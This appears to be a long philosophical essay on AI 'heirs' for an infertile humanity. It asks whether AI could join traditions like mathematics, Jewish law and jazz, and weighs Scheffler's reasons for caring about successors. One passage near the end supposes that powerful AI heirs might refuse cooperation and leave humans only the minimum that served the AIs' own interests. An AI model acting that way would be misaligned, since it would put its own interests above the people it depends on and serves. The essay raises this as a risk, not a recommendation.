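Mathematics seems relatively easy for AI to join, because a valid proof is valid whoever finds it. But finding a proof is only the first of five stages that Tao (2026) describes in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. The others are verifying the proof, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work, and putting the result into textbooks in its best form. AI has already sped up the first two stages, but Tao calls acceptance by the community "slow and human" and does not believe that journals can do without human referees. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), a computer check settles whether a statement is true, but the statement becomes mathematics only when the community accepts it.

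Hadari and Koberda draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who says that a mathematical practice consists of a language, a body of accepted statements, forms of reasoning, questions that people think important, and standards. They find that much of AI's visible output has added to the accepted statements without comparable changes to the language, questions or standards. They quote a criticism of OpenAI's October release: "Where are the conjectures?" But they see no reason why AI should stop at producing results.

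The Last Analogue similarly complains that language models in general can summarize an argument fluently but have not yet taken a disputed position in it that other participants need to resist. AI has prompted mathematicians to argue about what a proof is worth if no human understands it, but so far humans are conducting that argument.

If an AI did join a human tradition, it might be hard to say who the new member was. Hadari and Koberda doubt that a chatbot is a single agent, because its conversations with different users do not form one coherent life. Mathematics has a precedent in Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians. Bourbaki greatly influenced how mathematicians write, but the American Mathematical Society turned down his application to join as an individual.

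A contributor to a tradition need not be one person. Nicolas Bourbaki, for example, was the pseudonym of a group of mathematicians. But the group's members could defend or correct what they had written, and an AI participant would have to do the same. It would need to remember its earlier claims and withdraw the false ones.

Humans still decide who can join their traditions, and they disagree. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers questions blanket rules that only humans can receive credit, but also warns that mathematical culture and expertise could erode.

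### Jewish law

Jewish religious law, or halakha, is more particular about who may take part. Rabbis have begun to ask whether an AI could be a *posek*, an authority who rules on new questions. An AI might know every source, but a speaker on the Jewish podcast 18Forty says that rabbis' authority does not come from having the most information. Scribe Quarterly (2025) describes a view that authority comes from proven skill and from lineage, meaning who one's teachers were. An AI that had studied with a rabbi for years might have such a lineage. Today's chatbots have a weaker claim to one, because their makers generally do not reveal which texts the chatbots learned from.

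No amount of training would answer some of the other objections. Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* presents the argument that a posek needs divine help, which God would not give to an AI. *Can Artificial Intelligence Pasken?* ("pasken" is Yiddish for ruling on the law) collects further arguments, including that AI does not belong to the line of people who receive and transmit the tradition, and that the law reserves certain roles for humans, and specifically for Jews.

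The members of a tradition decide whom to admit by its own standards, even if outsiders find these arguments unconvincing. In the early eighteenth century, for example, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether a golem, an artificial man made by mystical means, could be one of the ten men required for public prayer, and ruled that it could not.

Jewish tradition also offers some support for AI participation. In Mosaic's *Can Artificial Intelligence Render Decisions of Jewish Law?* (2023), Gil Student cites the thirteenth-century Rabbi Isaac of Corbeil, who thought that anyone capable of giving a ruling has a duty to do so if nobody more capable is available. After the last human died, an AI might be the most capable candidate left, but only if the commandments could bind a machine. Rabbi Michael Abraham argues in *Man and Machine* that a posek, someone who rules on Jewish law, has to understand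 the situation as the questioner experiences it. He thinks a machine might be able to do this if empathy mainly consists of processing information about the person.

Accountability is another difficulty. Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025) quotes Rabbi Daniel Nevins, who wrote in 2019 that whipping a self-driving car would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat. Nevins was thinking of machines that could not refuse orders. Today's AI systems can refuse, but it is still unclear what holding one responsible for a bad ruling would mean.

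It is also unclear whom AI heirs' rulings on halakha, or Jewish law, would be for. Halakha governs matters such as what Jews eat and when they rest, and no Jews would be left to ask. Rabbis have continued to study the laws of Temple sacrifice for nearly two thousand years since the Romans destroyed the Temple, even though nobody can perform the sacrifices. But those rabbis considered themselves bound by the law, and many hoped to see the Temple rebuilt. AI heirs who studied the law without being bound by it would be more like historians of Judaism than participants in it.

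### Jazz and dance

Jazz has no formal admission procedure, and outsiders have often joined it. Django Reinhardt, a Romani guitarist born in Belgium, had no American ancestors and learned the music largely from American records. A fire had badly damaged two fingers of his left hand, but he developed a style that guitarists with healthy hands still imitate.

Jazz musicians need other players because they answer to each other while they perform. According to a famous story, the drummer Jo Jones stopped the teenage Charlie Parker in the middle of a solo in Kansas City in 1936 by throwing a cymbal at his feet, and the humiliated Parker went away to practice. A system that composed a thousand solos overnight and kept the best one would not be improvising with anybody. Shimon, a marimba-playing robot built at Georgia Tech, comes closer, since it listens to human musicians and responds as they play.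 But Shimon would have to care what the other players thought before a rebuke like Jones's could mean to it what it meant to Parker.

Bodies also shape the music. A saxophonist often ends a phrase because she needs air. Musicians whose instruments need no breath can phrase this way too, and the pianist Earl Hines became famous for playing melodies like a trumpeter. But Hines knew from his own body what it is to breathe, and he had played alongside trumpeters. Bodiless heirs could learn where the pauses usually fall by studying recordings, but after a few centuries they might see no reason to keep the pauses.

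Dance would be even harder for such heirs to take part in, because the dancer's body is the instrument. A robot might perform every step of *Swan Lake*, but part of what audiences admire is that a person who gets tired can make it look effortless. This weakens Aougab's comparison of mathematics with dance, since a proof, unlike a pirouette, doesn't require a body.

### Joining the living or following the dead

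AI heirs who joined a tradition while humans were still alive would have teachers. Tao points out that human papers often show where the author struggled, through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that readers pick up unwritten knowledge from these signs. A living teacher can pass on much more of this knowledge. Heirs who came later would have better records of jazz than the people who revived Cornish had of that language, but they would have no human musicians to ask.

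Living participants could also give the heirs reasons that an archive could not. A drummer's AI pupil might keep up the music partly out of loyalty to her, and she could say which changes she would welcome and which she would consider a betrayal. Beings who found her recordings a century after her death could admire and learn from them, but they would not be acting out of loyalty to someone they had known.

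However, acceptance by living people does not guarantee that an heir is taking part. The last humans might be lonely enough to welcome a flattering imitator. People can also be wrong to refuse. The Vienna Philharmonic did not admit women as full members until 1997, although many women had long been able to play the music.

AI that joined early could also damage the tradition it joined. People become experts by working through problems that AI can now solve for them. Hadari and Koberda warn that if human intellectual traditions disappeared, we could not assume AI would restore them. They think we owe future generations the chance to take part in intellectual life, even if humans are no longer needed to make discoveries. On this view, AI should join mathematics in a way that leaves room for human students.

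In the infertile world, AI apprentices would soon have no young people to crowd out. The last mathematicians and drummers would have decades left to teach, but eventually their only human students would be each other. If an AI apprentice could learn from them, argue back and care how the practice went, these teachers could remain custodians of the traditions they had inherited.

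## Being remembered and at home in the future

An AI that learned to drum from one of the last musicians could carry on more than her music, because it would also have known her. Scheffler thinks people want this kind of personal tie to the world after their deaths, which he calls a personalized relation to the future. He doubts that nonhuman persons could give us one, and this is the only reason he spells out for thinking they would not seem as good to us as human survivors.

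### A party one had to leave early

Few people hope to outlive everyone they love, partly because we don't want our friends to die young, and partly because dying first spares us the grief of losing them. Scheffler drily calls our own death an efficient way to organize a personal disaster, since we lose everyone at once.

Suppose a grandmother cooks lunch for her family every Sunday. She can picture the lunches going on after her death, and imagine walking in and picking up the conversation. Scheffler suggests that people also find it comforting, odd as it sounds, that their deaths will break off relationships that matter to others. The future then looks less like a blank, or a room full of strangers, and more like "a party one had to leave early". Her family will remember her too, and many people seem to feel that being gone really consists in being forgotten.

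Scheffler argues that this isn't irrational, even though she will be just as dead either way and the people who remember her will soon die too. In his view, she makes no mistake in reasoning and believes nothing false, and she knows she won't be at the lunch. She doesn't need children either, because friends can give her the same comfort. He finds a similar wish in people who believe in heaven, who usually imagine being with those they love. He wonders how much an eternity alone would appeal to them.

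A community or nation can also make the future feel personal. A Breton who hopes there will still be Bretons in 2500 doesn't expect them to know her name, but she can think that if she somehow came back, she would be "socially at home". The relatives who remember you will probably die within a few decades, and although a nation may last for centuries, its people will forget almost everyone who belonged to it. An AI that had known you and lasted as long as a nation might remember you for centuries.

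### Who could make us feel at home

Scheffler gives his doubt about nonhuman persons only a sentence. Spelled out, the argument might run:

1. We want to picture the world after our deaths as a social world in which we still have a place.
2. We can do this only if we can imagine being socially at home among the people who will live in it.
3. We could not imagine being at home among nonhuman persons.
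4. So their survival would not give us something we want, and that human survival would give us.

The second premise is too strong. A villager whose son has moved to Tokyo may be unable to imagine living there, but she can easily imagine him opening the door to her. That one relationship gives her a place in a city where she would otherwise be lost. So it should be enough that somebody in the future knows and cares about us, even if we would find everything else there bewildering.

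The third premise is plausible for the beings Scheffler had in mind, a new species that appears suddenly as humans disappear and that none of us would have met. The premise is less plausible for AI that had lived among us. It also raises the question of how much at home we would be among our own distant descendants.

The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases several conversations on this question. The economist Robin Hanson argues that human values could eventually change to any degree, with or without AI. People in the ancient world would object that we no longer worship their gods, respect family lineages or defer to our elders. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of our world and see much to like. Mowshowitz himself would be mostly content with a galaxy-wide civilization that had the values of China in 2000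 BC. He thinks something about biological humans has kept their societies within a range he can accept.

A Londoner from 1526 who arrived today would support both of them. She would recognize a wedding, a baby and a hangover, but few people would understand why she worried so much about purgatory. Someone from today would probably find a similar mix of shared and lost concerns in 2526, unless people had redesigned their bodies by then, in which case Mowshowitz's reason for confidence would no longer apply.

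Hanson also suspects that people who fear future AIs more than future humans are simply favoring their own group. As *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs his view, they wrongly expect AIs to be more likely to murder and steal, and more likely to create a future without value. Even if he is right about both, the wish to be at home in the future is another reason to prefer human successors. That wish is partial, but there is nothing wrong with that, just as it isn't prejudice for the grandmother to want her own family at lunch.

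### An old colleague and a stranger in 2526

Suppose Ruth, a country vet, has worked with the same AI for thirty years. It came along on night calls, knew which farmers never paid, and argued with her about operating on old dogs. It will remember her after she dies, while Anna, a human who will be alive in 2526, will never hear of Ruth.

If Ruth imagines coming back, she can picture resuming the argument about old dogs with the AI. She would have to introduce herself to Anna, though Anna would know what it is to be cold at three in the morning. The AI offers Ruth roughly what a family does, while Anna offers her something closer to what a nation does. Scheffler's description begins with particular people who will "remember and care for one", and the AI seems to fit it better than Anna does.

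This assumes that the AI cares about Ruth and doesn't merely keep a record of her. Even if it does care, the record could be a problem. Human friends forget most of what we say, and what they remember is usually kinder than a transcript. An AI that could replay every sharp word from thirty years of night calls would know Ruth extremely well, but she might not look forward to meeting it again.

The AI also has to outlast Ruth. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports on interviews about intimate relationships with conversational AI. Some participants said that losing an AI partner because a company closed the service or discontinued the model would be like the death of a loved one. Ruth's AI could disappear in the same way while she was still working, or the company could keep the model but delete its memories of her. Someone would have to maintain those memories for centuries. *Eigenism*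 (2026) suggests that later minds might do this because they want their own successors to do the same for them.

In the infertile world, Ruth has less choice about who will remember her. Her human friends will all be dead within a few decades, and no younger people will have heard stories about her. The AI may be the only one left who knew her. She might much prefer to be remembered by human friends and still be very glad that the AI remembers her.

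Danaher thinks it might be an advantage if artificial offspring were willing to form individual relationships with the humans who made them, but probably not a requirement. He points out that people in the infertile world would despair even about strangers. This shows that we want more from the future than personal ties, but we might still lose something without them.

Most people will never work with an AI for thirty years, but many leave behind a lot of writing. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, the economist Tyler Cowen advises anyone who wants intellectual immortality to write for AI systems, because human readers eventually forget almost everyone, including the famous. He recommends telling AI systems what upsets you and what you treasure, so that future AI versions of you will be more lifelike. He expects some users of these versions to be human, such as great-grandchildren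 who want to know what you thought.

The blogger Scott Alexander has the opposite reaction in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. The idea of AI modeling him closely enough to recreate him gives him the creeps, and he doesn't want to be "an ape in some transhuman zoo". The grandmother's family may know far less about her than a zookeeper knows about an ape, but they want her back at the table rather than on display. If our heirs remembered us the way Alexander fears, we wouldn't be forgotten, but we also wouldn't have a place among them.

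### Surviving in other people

Scheffler thinks our dependence on future strangers shows the limits of our egoism. Altshuler thinks our concern for the collective afterlife is largely concern for our own survival.

He first objects, much as Hiller does, that we cannot say which matters more to us. We chose our projects knowing that we would die, so it is no surprise that the thought of death doesn't undermine them. Immortal beings might set out to record the end of every star. If they suddenly became mortal, their projects would probably collapse too.

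Altshuler then asks why people want to leave traces of themselves, such as books, children or gravestones. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought we want others to know that the traces are ours. Altshuler thinks it matters more that the traces express who we are, since people seem to care more about having descendants than about everyone knowing whose descendants they are.

To explain how traces could amount to survival, Altshuler turns to Derek Parfit, who held that survival is a matter of degree and consists of connections between experiences. Death ends the direct connections, such as your memories of your childhood. Less direct ones continue when somebody remembers you or acts on your advice. Parfit wrote that his own death seemed less bad once he saw this. Altshuler infers that the collective afterlife matters to us as a modest version of a personal one. If Parfit is wrong about survival,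 valuing the collective afterlife in this way is irrational, but people may still do it.

On this view, it makes little difference what species our successors belong to. Altshuler says the afterlife we need is "perhaps not necessarily a human one". If Ruth's AI is conscious and still asks itself what she would have done about an old dog, more of her survives in it than in Anna. Rhinos we had saved from extinction would give us less of an afterlife, because they would not remember us or respond to anyone as an individual. Altshuler still regards the survival of other species as the next best thing to an afterlife, and concludes that we should care more about the species that humanity's survival threatens to destroy. But this reason to protect rhinos would weaken once better successors came along.

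The wish to survive probably doesn't explain most of our concern for the future. Imagine learning that humanity will flourish for a million years but every trace of you will be gone in two hundred. Most of us already expect something like this and get on with our lives. If we cared about the future mainly as a way of surviving, the news should trouble us about as much as learning that everyone will be gone by then.

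Altshuler could answer that influence lasts longer than memory, because one kindness can lead to others long after everyone has forgotten who began it. He also grants that we may have other reasons to value the collective afterlife, but he suspects it may give our projects less meaning once we notice that we want it as a means of survival, especially if we don't accept Parfit's theory.

### People who do not see their lives as stories

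Perhaps only some people want a personalized relation to the future. Cholbi argues that this wish depends on what the philosopher Galen Strawson calls a Narrative outlook. Narrative people experience themselves as lasting from the past into the future and see their lives as stories. Episodic people know that they have a past and a future as human beings, but have little sense that their present self existed before or will exist later.

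For Narrative people, death usually interrupts their story before they can finish it. Cholbi reads Scheffler as saying that later generations can complete our stories by keeping our values alive. But even human heirs may not write the ending we wanted. One of Cholbi's examples of an unfinished story is Mark Twain's *The Mysterious Stranger*. Twain's literary executor published a version in 1916 after cutting long passages, adding a character and taking the ending from a different draft.

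Episodic people have no story to complete, so they can drop the first premise of the argument against nonhuman persons. They may still hope that humanity lasts, because a longer future would contain more good. Cholbi thinks this reason is at least as respectable as the Narrative one, which he calls "strangely egoistic".

He traces the difference to two views of time. Scheffler describes valuing as an attempt to control time, by insisting that we decide what matters however much things change. Successors who share our values let us continue the attempt after death. On the other view, time is just room for good things to happen, and any moment will do. AI heirs with good lives could fill it as well as humans could, without having to remember anybody, though an empty future would be better than one filled with wretched lives.

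Cholbi doesn't choose between these views, and he knows of no systematic study of how common each outlook is. His Episodic people also have a different concern from the one in Scheffler's conjecture. They would regret losing a good future, but might go on happily with their own work without one.

### When no human peoples are left

Peoples have died out before, but other people have always outlived them. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* points out that the last members of a nation are therefore in a different position from the last human beings. When Grizelda Kristiņa, the last native speaker of Livonian, died in Canada in 2013, people in Latvia still counted themselves as Livonians, and some of them had learned the language. In the infertile world, every people would die out at about the same time, with no human neighbors to take in its last members or write its history.

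Some groups might easily continue among AI heirs. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson treats the division between humans and AI as only one of many over which people take sides, like those between *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* fans or between followers of Plato and Aristotle. He expects AIs to carry on these disputes with real feeling. The AI researcher Katja Grace replies that a chatbot can only pretend to care about *Star Trek*, and only briefly. If later AIs did care, a devoted Platonist might feel more at home with AIs who shared her views than with human followers of Aristotle.

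Nations are a harder case, because people usually belong to them by birth or upbringing. Heirs who spoke every human language might preserve Breton very well, but it would be one of several thousand to them, and a Breton patriot wants it to be somebody's own language. She might find more comfort in a separate community of AIs that had grown up among the last Bretons and spoke Breton with each other. She could imagine talking with them in Breton, and perhaps agreeing with their complaints about Paris.

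For other people, no amount of shared culture would be enough. An Armenian whose great-grandparents survived the genocide that began in 1915 may above all want there to be Armenians in the future. AI heirs could speak Armenian and commemorate the dead every April, and she might be deeply grateful, but they would not be the children her great-grandparents had hoped for.

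## Interest, love, valuation and reciprocity as reasons to care about AI successors

The Armenian's wish comes from an attachment she already has, and Scheffler thinks most people have a similar attachment to humanity as a whole. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler argues that such attachments give us strong reasons to want human generations to continue and flourish, quite apart from any moral duty to promote the good. He describes four kinds of reason:

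- Reasons of interest: we are better off if our activities are worthwhile, and many of them would lose their value if humanity were about to end.
- Reasons of love: many of us love humanity, and people who love something do not want to see it harmed or destroyed.
- Reasons of valuation: most of the things we value, from songs to friendships, would disappear along with people.
- Reasons of reciprocity: later generations depend on us, but we also depend on them, because we need them in order to stay confident that what we do is worthwhile.

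All four reasons concern human generations. In the summary of his 2025 chapter on meaning and value, Scheffler is concerned with the survival of humanity, and the threats he names are climate change and nuclear proliferation. He writes of our "successors", a word that could include machines, but he doesn't mention artificial ones. The publisher describes his recent book *One Life to Lead* as an account of what it means to lead "a recognizably human life". His old footnote on nonhuman persons is still the best guide to what he might think of AI heirs, so anyone who wants to apply the four reasons to them has to work out the details.

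### Interest

Reasons of interest extend fairly easily to AI heirs, who could restore the point of many activities that human extinction threatens. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, note that Scheffler also values projects that outlast us because they help us think more imaginatively "about human societies and the possibilities open to them". A political theorist who works out a fairer voting system hopes that some society will try it. AI heirs might try it if they held elections, though they would have less use for her ideas about how to raise children.

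This reason is weak, though, as long as we expect human successors. A cancer researcher who can count on human patients for centuries gains little from also having AI heirs, just as Hiller's desert traveler hardly misses the apples while there are still oranges.

In her review of Scheffler's book, Greaves questions whether we need successors in order to live well. If future generations are coming, a good life may be one that takes them into account, but it doesn't follow that our lives would be worse if none were coming. A man whose sister is in the hospital lives better if he visits her than if he ignores her, but a man without a sister is not worse off for having nobody to visit. Greaves also doubts that it is healthy to want to be needed, and suggests we might do better to appreciate the present for its own sake.

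Her point applies to Danaher's argument for artificial offspring. If AI heirs were on their way, we might well have reason to teach them and write for them. But Danaher needs the stronger claim that creating such beings would give our lives more meaning than finding other things to do.

### What we love when we love humanity

Scheffler thinks our interest in the future shows that we already care about humanity for its own sake. People spend their lives on work whose greatest benefits will come after they die, which would be odd if they had no concern for those who will benefit. Meijers and Wolters suggest that love is therefore arguably the fundamental reason for caring. If they are right, our reasons to care about AI heirs depend largely on whether we love them or could come to love them.

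People who love something usually want it to do well even when they get nothing out of it. A mother whose son has cut off contact and changed his name is still glad to hear that he is happy. Suppose we learned that humans will be thriving in ten thousand years, but that nothing we do will influence them. Kauppinen may be right that this would be demoralizing, but most of us would probably also be glad for those people, which suggests that we love humanity to some degree as well as having an interest in it. If the same news were about an AI civilization that had forgotten us, we might feel only the mild goodwill we would feel toward happy strangers on a distant planet.

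The philosopher Wallace argues that the humanity we love is a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history, not just a biological kind. Someone who loves humanity in this sense wants that history to go on, but this love doesn't give her reasons to care directly about what happens to individual future people. Similarly, a man can want his village to survive without thinking about any of the children who will grow up there.

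Wallace's account explains why AI heirs are an awkward case, since they could keep the meanings going without belonging to the species that produced them. Crocker's captive children do belong to the species, but by Wallace's standard they have lost much of what we love. Crocker thinks we might still love them, because our love is for our own species.

Wallace adds that our biological limits shape nearly all meaningful human activities, including art, science and athletics. If genetic enhancement changed those limits too much, the activities might seem to lose their value. AI heirs would have different limits from the start. They could cover the distance of a marathon, but if they couldn't tire, they wouldn't be doing what a marathon runner does. They might have hard tasks of their own, such as keeping a civilization going on very little energy, but people who love humanity would have no special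 reason to care about those tasks.

Shiffrin thinks people care about the practice of valuing as well as the particular things they value. Wallace accepts that we might care about this practice in general but regards the concern as part of our attachment to humanity. This seems too narrow, since we could be pleased to learn that beings in another galaxy had long ago loved music, even if they had no connection with us. We could be at least as pleased that our AI heirs would value things.

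### Humanity's own value

The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Finneron-Burns reports in *‘Humanity’* that Frick thinks humanity is special because of capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the ability to make and appreciate art, and a sense of history. AI heirs might have all of these, but Wallace points out that Frick also includes cultural traditions and parent-child relationships, which newly designed minds might not have.

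Even if an AI civilization would have final value, Frick's view gives us little reason to create one. He thinks we respond properly to such value by cherishing and protecting whatever has it, which doesn't commit us to making more of it. Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can respect without building another. She objects that humanity is more like a forest, which will disappear unless new trees replace the ones that die.

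We can apply her comparison to AI heirs. If they would be new trees in the old forest, Frick's view gives us a reason to create them when humans are dying out. If they would be a second forest, it gives us a reason to look after them once they exist, but not to create them.

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so she thinks humanity would end if machines replaced us, however much they achieved. She admits that requiring human bodies means explaining why they matter. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. From the cosmic point of view, it may not matter which species makes art and discoveries, but we feel kinship with our own.

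Finneron-Burns then concludes that a future with intelligent life and no humans would be "no better" than human extinction, which implies that AI heirs could not even console us. Kinship does not support so strong a claim. It can explain why we would rather have human successors, but not why AI successors would be no better than none. A father who would save his own child before a neighbor's still thinks it better for the neighbor's child to live than for both to die.

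### Whether we could become attached to AI heirs

Metz stresses attachment to humanity over contribution to its future, and he thinks this attachment gives our lives much of their meaning. For example, a bedridden man can be heartened by the end of smallpox even though he did nothing to bring it about.

If contribution alone mattered, AI heirs could make our lives more meaningful by putting our work to good use. On Metz's account, we would also have to care how they fared, or see their success as part of humanity's.

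It is hard to become attached to something that does not exist yet. In the lectures on which the 2018 book is based, Scheffler argued that we cannot value friends we have yet to make, or children yet to be conceived, in the way we value those we already have. Future humans do not exist yet either, but they will belong to humanity, which we can love now because it already exists. Future AIs could matter to us in this way only if they too would belong to something that already exists.

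Ruth, the vet who worked with the same AI for thirty years, might have reason to care about its successors. She could hope later versions of her colleague would flourish, much as she hopes the practice will. People might also come to love a civilization in which humans and machines had lived together for generations, and then care about its future machines for the same reason they care about its future children. But nobody can simply decide to feel this love, and an infertile humanity might not have enough time to develop it.

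Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to prolong our species will be partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favor ending the species sooner, so our descendants could face a tragic choice. AI heirs could create such a conflict, because impartial reasons might favor Shiller's plan to give them our resources, while the last people's attachments favored having another generation of children.

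### Singing, jokes and friendship

Scheffler writes that "the future of humanity is the future of value", because without people there would be nobody to value anything. In *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life and What Happens After We Die*, Nyholm restates the point to say that the future needs human beings "or other valuing beings", which makes room for AI heirs, provided they can value things.

Scheffler gives seven examples of what we would lose, and Greaves quotes them in her review. The table lists what each would require of AI heirs.

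| Example | What AI heirs would need |
|---|---|
| Beautiful singing | A voice, and someone who can hear the beauty in it |
| Graceful dancing | Bodies that can also move clumsily |
| Intimate friendship | Affection, and something to confide |
| Warm family celebrations | Ties like those between relatives |
| Hilarious jokes | Someone who finds them funny |
| Gestures of kindness | Someone who needs help or comfort |
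| Displays of solidarity | A hardship or danger to face together |

Singing is the easiest of these to continue, because machines can already produce the sound, and the only doubt is whether a conscious listener would hear it. Joking could also continue, although many of our jokes would stop being funny. A joke about a man who refuses to ask for directions needs an audience that knows such men. AI heirs might instead laugh about a colleague that keeps restoring itself from the wrong backup.

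Besides enjoying good conversation, friends choose what to tell each other, and part of their intimacy comes from trusting each other with things they keep from everyone else. If AI heirs could read each other's memories at will, they would have nothing to confide. They might still be devoted to each other, as identical twins who share everything can be, but designers who wanted to preserve friendship would be wise to give them some privacy.

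Kindness and solidarity depend on things going wrong, as when someone brings soup to a sick neighbor. The sturdy AI offspring Danaher describes would therefore have fewer occasions for kindness, though they could still be lonely or fail at something they cared about. It would be perverse to make them suffer so that they could comfort each other.

AI heirs could have several of the kinds of thing on this list without having the particular ones we value. For example, a woman who values family celebrations may be thinking of her own family's New Year party, and AI heirs who gathered every winter would not continue that tradition.

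### Reciprocity between generations

People who will live in three hundred years cannot do anything to us, so exchange with them seems impossible. Scheffler replies that our confidence and peace of mind still depend on expecting them to exist. Greaves compares Scheffler's idea to two people who regularly scratch each other's backs.

In the infertile world, humans and AI heirs could depend on each other in a similar way, since the heirs would need us to build them and we would need them to give our work a future. But this reciprocity adds little to reasons of interest. Greaves regards reciprocity as an add-on to interest even in the human case, and we depend on AI heirs for meaning only insofar as they can restore the value of what we do.

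Corvino (2022), in *Why we need future generations*, thinks our dependence on later people is mainly economic. His best example is the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France, which employed more than 15,000 workers and opened in 1994. A private company paid for it largely with borrowed money and did not pay a dividend until 2009. Investors were willing to wait because they expected people, including some not yet born, to use the tunnel for decades, and in that sense future passengers helped pay the workers' wages.

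Corvino says the same of much corporate research and government borrowing. He argues that even very distant generations matter in this way. If we learned that the sun would explode in 2100, then by 2070 middle-aged people would find it hard to borrow and would have little reason to honor their elders' debts. Investors in 2040 could foresee this, so they would already hesitate to buy long-term bonds. The loss of people who would have lived in the next century would therefore harm people who expected to die long before it began.

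Corvino accepts that many activities would also lose value in the infertile world. But he denies that this loss is enough to support a strong form of reciprocity, because people have other reasons to work. He sorts these into career (which includes pay and personal fulfillment), community (standing in the eyes of others) and cause. To separate them, he imagines that aliens release an undetectable infertility virus and tell only a cancer researcher, whom they will kill if she reveals it within a year.

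The researcher now knows that no future patients will benefit from her work. But she still has her salary, the pleasure of solving hard problems and the admiration of her colleagues, so Corvino thinks she has no decisive reason to stop. A year later the news gets out. Investors withdraw their money, and others come to see her research as a waste of time. Corvino thinks she would give up then, a year after learning that her work would not help future patients. He concludes that we need future generations mainly because they keep the economy going.

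This argument is weaker than it looks. The researcher keeps her salary and reputation during the secret year only because everyone else believes her work will help future patients. So her economic reasons seem to depend on other people's confidence in the cause. Scheffler's conjecture also concerns whether she would still believe in her work, and a person can lose that belief and still work for the pay. The aliens' threat gives her a further reason to act as if nothing has changed.

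Corvino's economic model still raises the practical question of what AI heirs would buy. They would want electricity and computer chips, and perhaps freight trains to carry spare parts, but not schools or hip replacements. In the infertile world, an investor could therefore put money into a power station with some confidence, but not into a toy factory. The heirs could also replace the young people who normally buy the assets older people have saved. A woman of seventy could sell an AI a bond that would not mature until long after her death, and live on the proceeds. This would work only if the law allowed AIs to own property and the AIs wanted to own it.

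### Partners who can refuse

Unlike remote descendants, AI heirs could live alongside us, so reciprocity with them need not be as strange as Scheffler's version, in which one side does not exist yet. For example, AIs could look after the last humans in return for legal protection and a secure power supply. AIs that came into existence only after the last human died could not make such an exchange with us, though they might feel indebted to those who made their existence possible.

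AIs can reciprocate only if they want something and are able to refuse. A dishwasher does not cooperate with the owner who pays for its electricity, because it wants nothing and cannot refuse to run. If designers built heirs that could not help serving us, the heirs would give us a great deal without reciprocating.

Corvino points out that unborn people cannot reject whatever we offer them. He argues that it is rational for the living to give them the minimum they need to carry on our projects, since that secures the economic benefits for us. AI heirs could refuse such an arrangement, and if they became more powerful than us, they could leave us with the minimum that served their own interests. If they no longer gained anything from cooperating, mutual advantage would give them no reason to leave us anything, so the last humans would be much safer with heirs who cared about them.

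Another, older idea is that later people can benefit earlier ones by doing what they wanted. Crocker remarks that common sense denies that the future can benefit the past, yet people regard wills as almost sacred. In his example, Amy leaves money for veterinary research, and we should spend it on that because she wanted us to. Corvino does not think posthumous interests can support broad duties of justice between generations. But if Amy does benefit when her wishes come true, AI heirs could be excellent executors. They could keep funding the research for a thousand years, long after human trustees would have lost interest or legally redirected the money.

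### Whether caring is a reason to care

Greaves objects that Scheffler mainly describes what already matters to us, and this objection applies especially to his reasons of love and valuation. Someone who asks why she should worry about future people will then ask why she should love humanity, or want beautiful singing to continue after she dies, and these questions are much like the first.

Greaves prefers to start from the fact that the world would be much better if future people existed and had good lives. On this broadly utilitarian view, we love humanity and enjoy helping it because we recognize that future people matter. Scheffler's reasons are then real, but they depend on that recognition. Greaves adds that this view doesn't have to make everything a duty, since we can have a moral reason to do something without being obliged to do it.

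Nyholm interprets Scheffler more sympathetically. He suggests that Scheffler is concerned with what Williams called internal reasons, which depend on what a person already cares about deep down. For example, a man who loves his garden has a reason to water it that his neighbors lack, and he doesn't need to prove that everyone ought to love it.

The dispute matters a great deal in practice for AI heirs. Most people love humanity to some degree, so Scheffler can appeal to what they feel. Few people love machines that nobody has built, so for most people reasons of love support AI heirs only to the extent that the heirs would continue some part of humanity. An AI successionist who feels no attachment to humanity would have no reason of this kind to preserve it. On Greaves's approach, the good lives of AI heirs would count whether or not anyone felt attached to the heirs, provided that the heirs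 were conscious and their lives could go well or badly.

Meijers and Wolters also wonder how much weight Scheffler's reasons carry. They compare him to someone who explains at length why rich people have nonmoral reasons to end global poverty. Such reasons may exist, but they are trivial compared with how bad poverty is. Similarly, if we could create beings capable of misery, the risk of making them miserable would matter far more than whether they gave our novels a future.

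But they think Scheffler's reasons could lead to moral obligations among people alive now. If we all need successors to live worthwhile lives, and justice requires us to protect each other's chance to do so, we may owe it to our *contemporaries* to make sure successors exist. In the infertile world, engineers who could build AI heirs might then owe it to everyone else to try. However, other people might find the thought of such heirs unbearable, and they too could say that their lives were losing value.

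### Creating successors for our own sake

Greaves criticizes most harshly one reading of Scheffler's reasons of interest, on which future generations matter because they make our own lives better. The happiness of quadrillions of people may depend on what we do, and Greaves thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to give much attention instead to the fact that believing those people will exist makes us feel better about our lives as we cycle to work or hang out the laundry.

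Scheffler rejects this reading. He says we have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because they already matter to us, and that they do not matter to us solely because of that interest. Greaves finds the reply obscure. As she understands it, it avoids the charge of selfishness by making reasons of interest redundant, since our actual reasons to care about future generations are then either reasons of love and valuation or ordinary moral reasons.

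Altshuler describes a similar reply from Simone de Beauvoir, who denied that our need for others to take up our projects is egoistic. In her view, people's projects determine their interests. A teacher who wants her pupils to do well is better off when they do, but only because she already cares about them.

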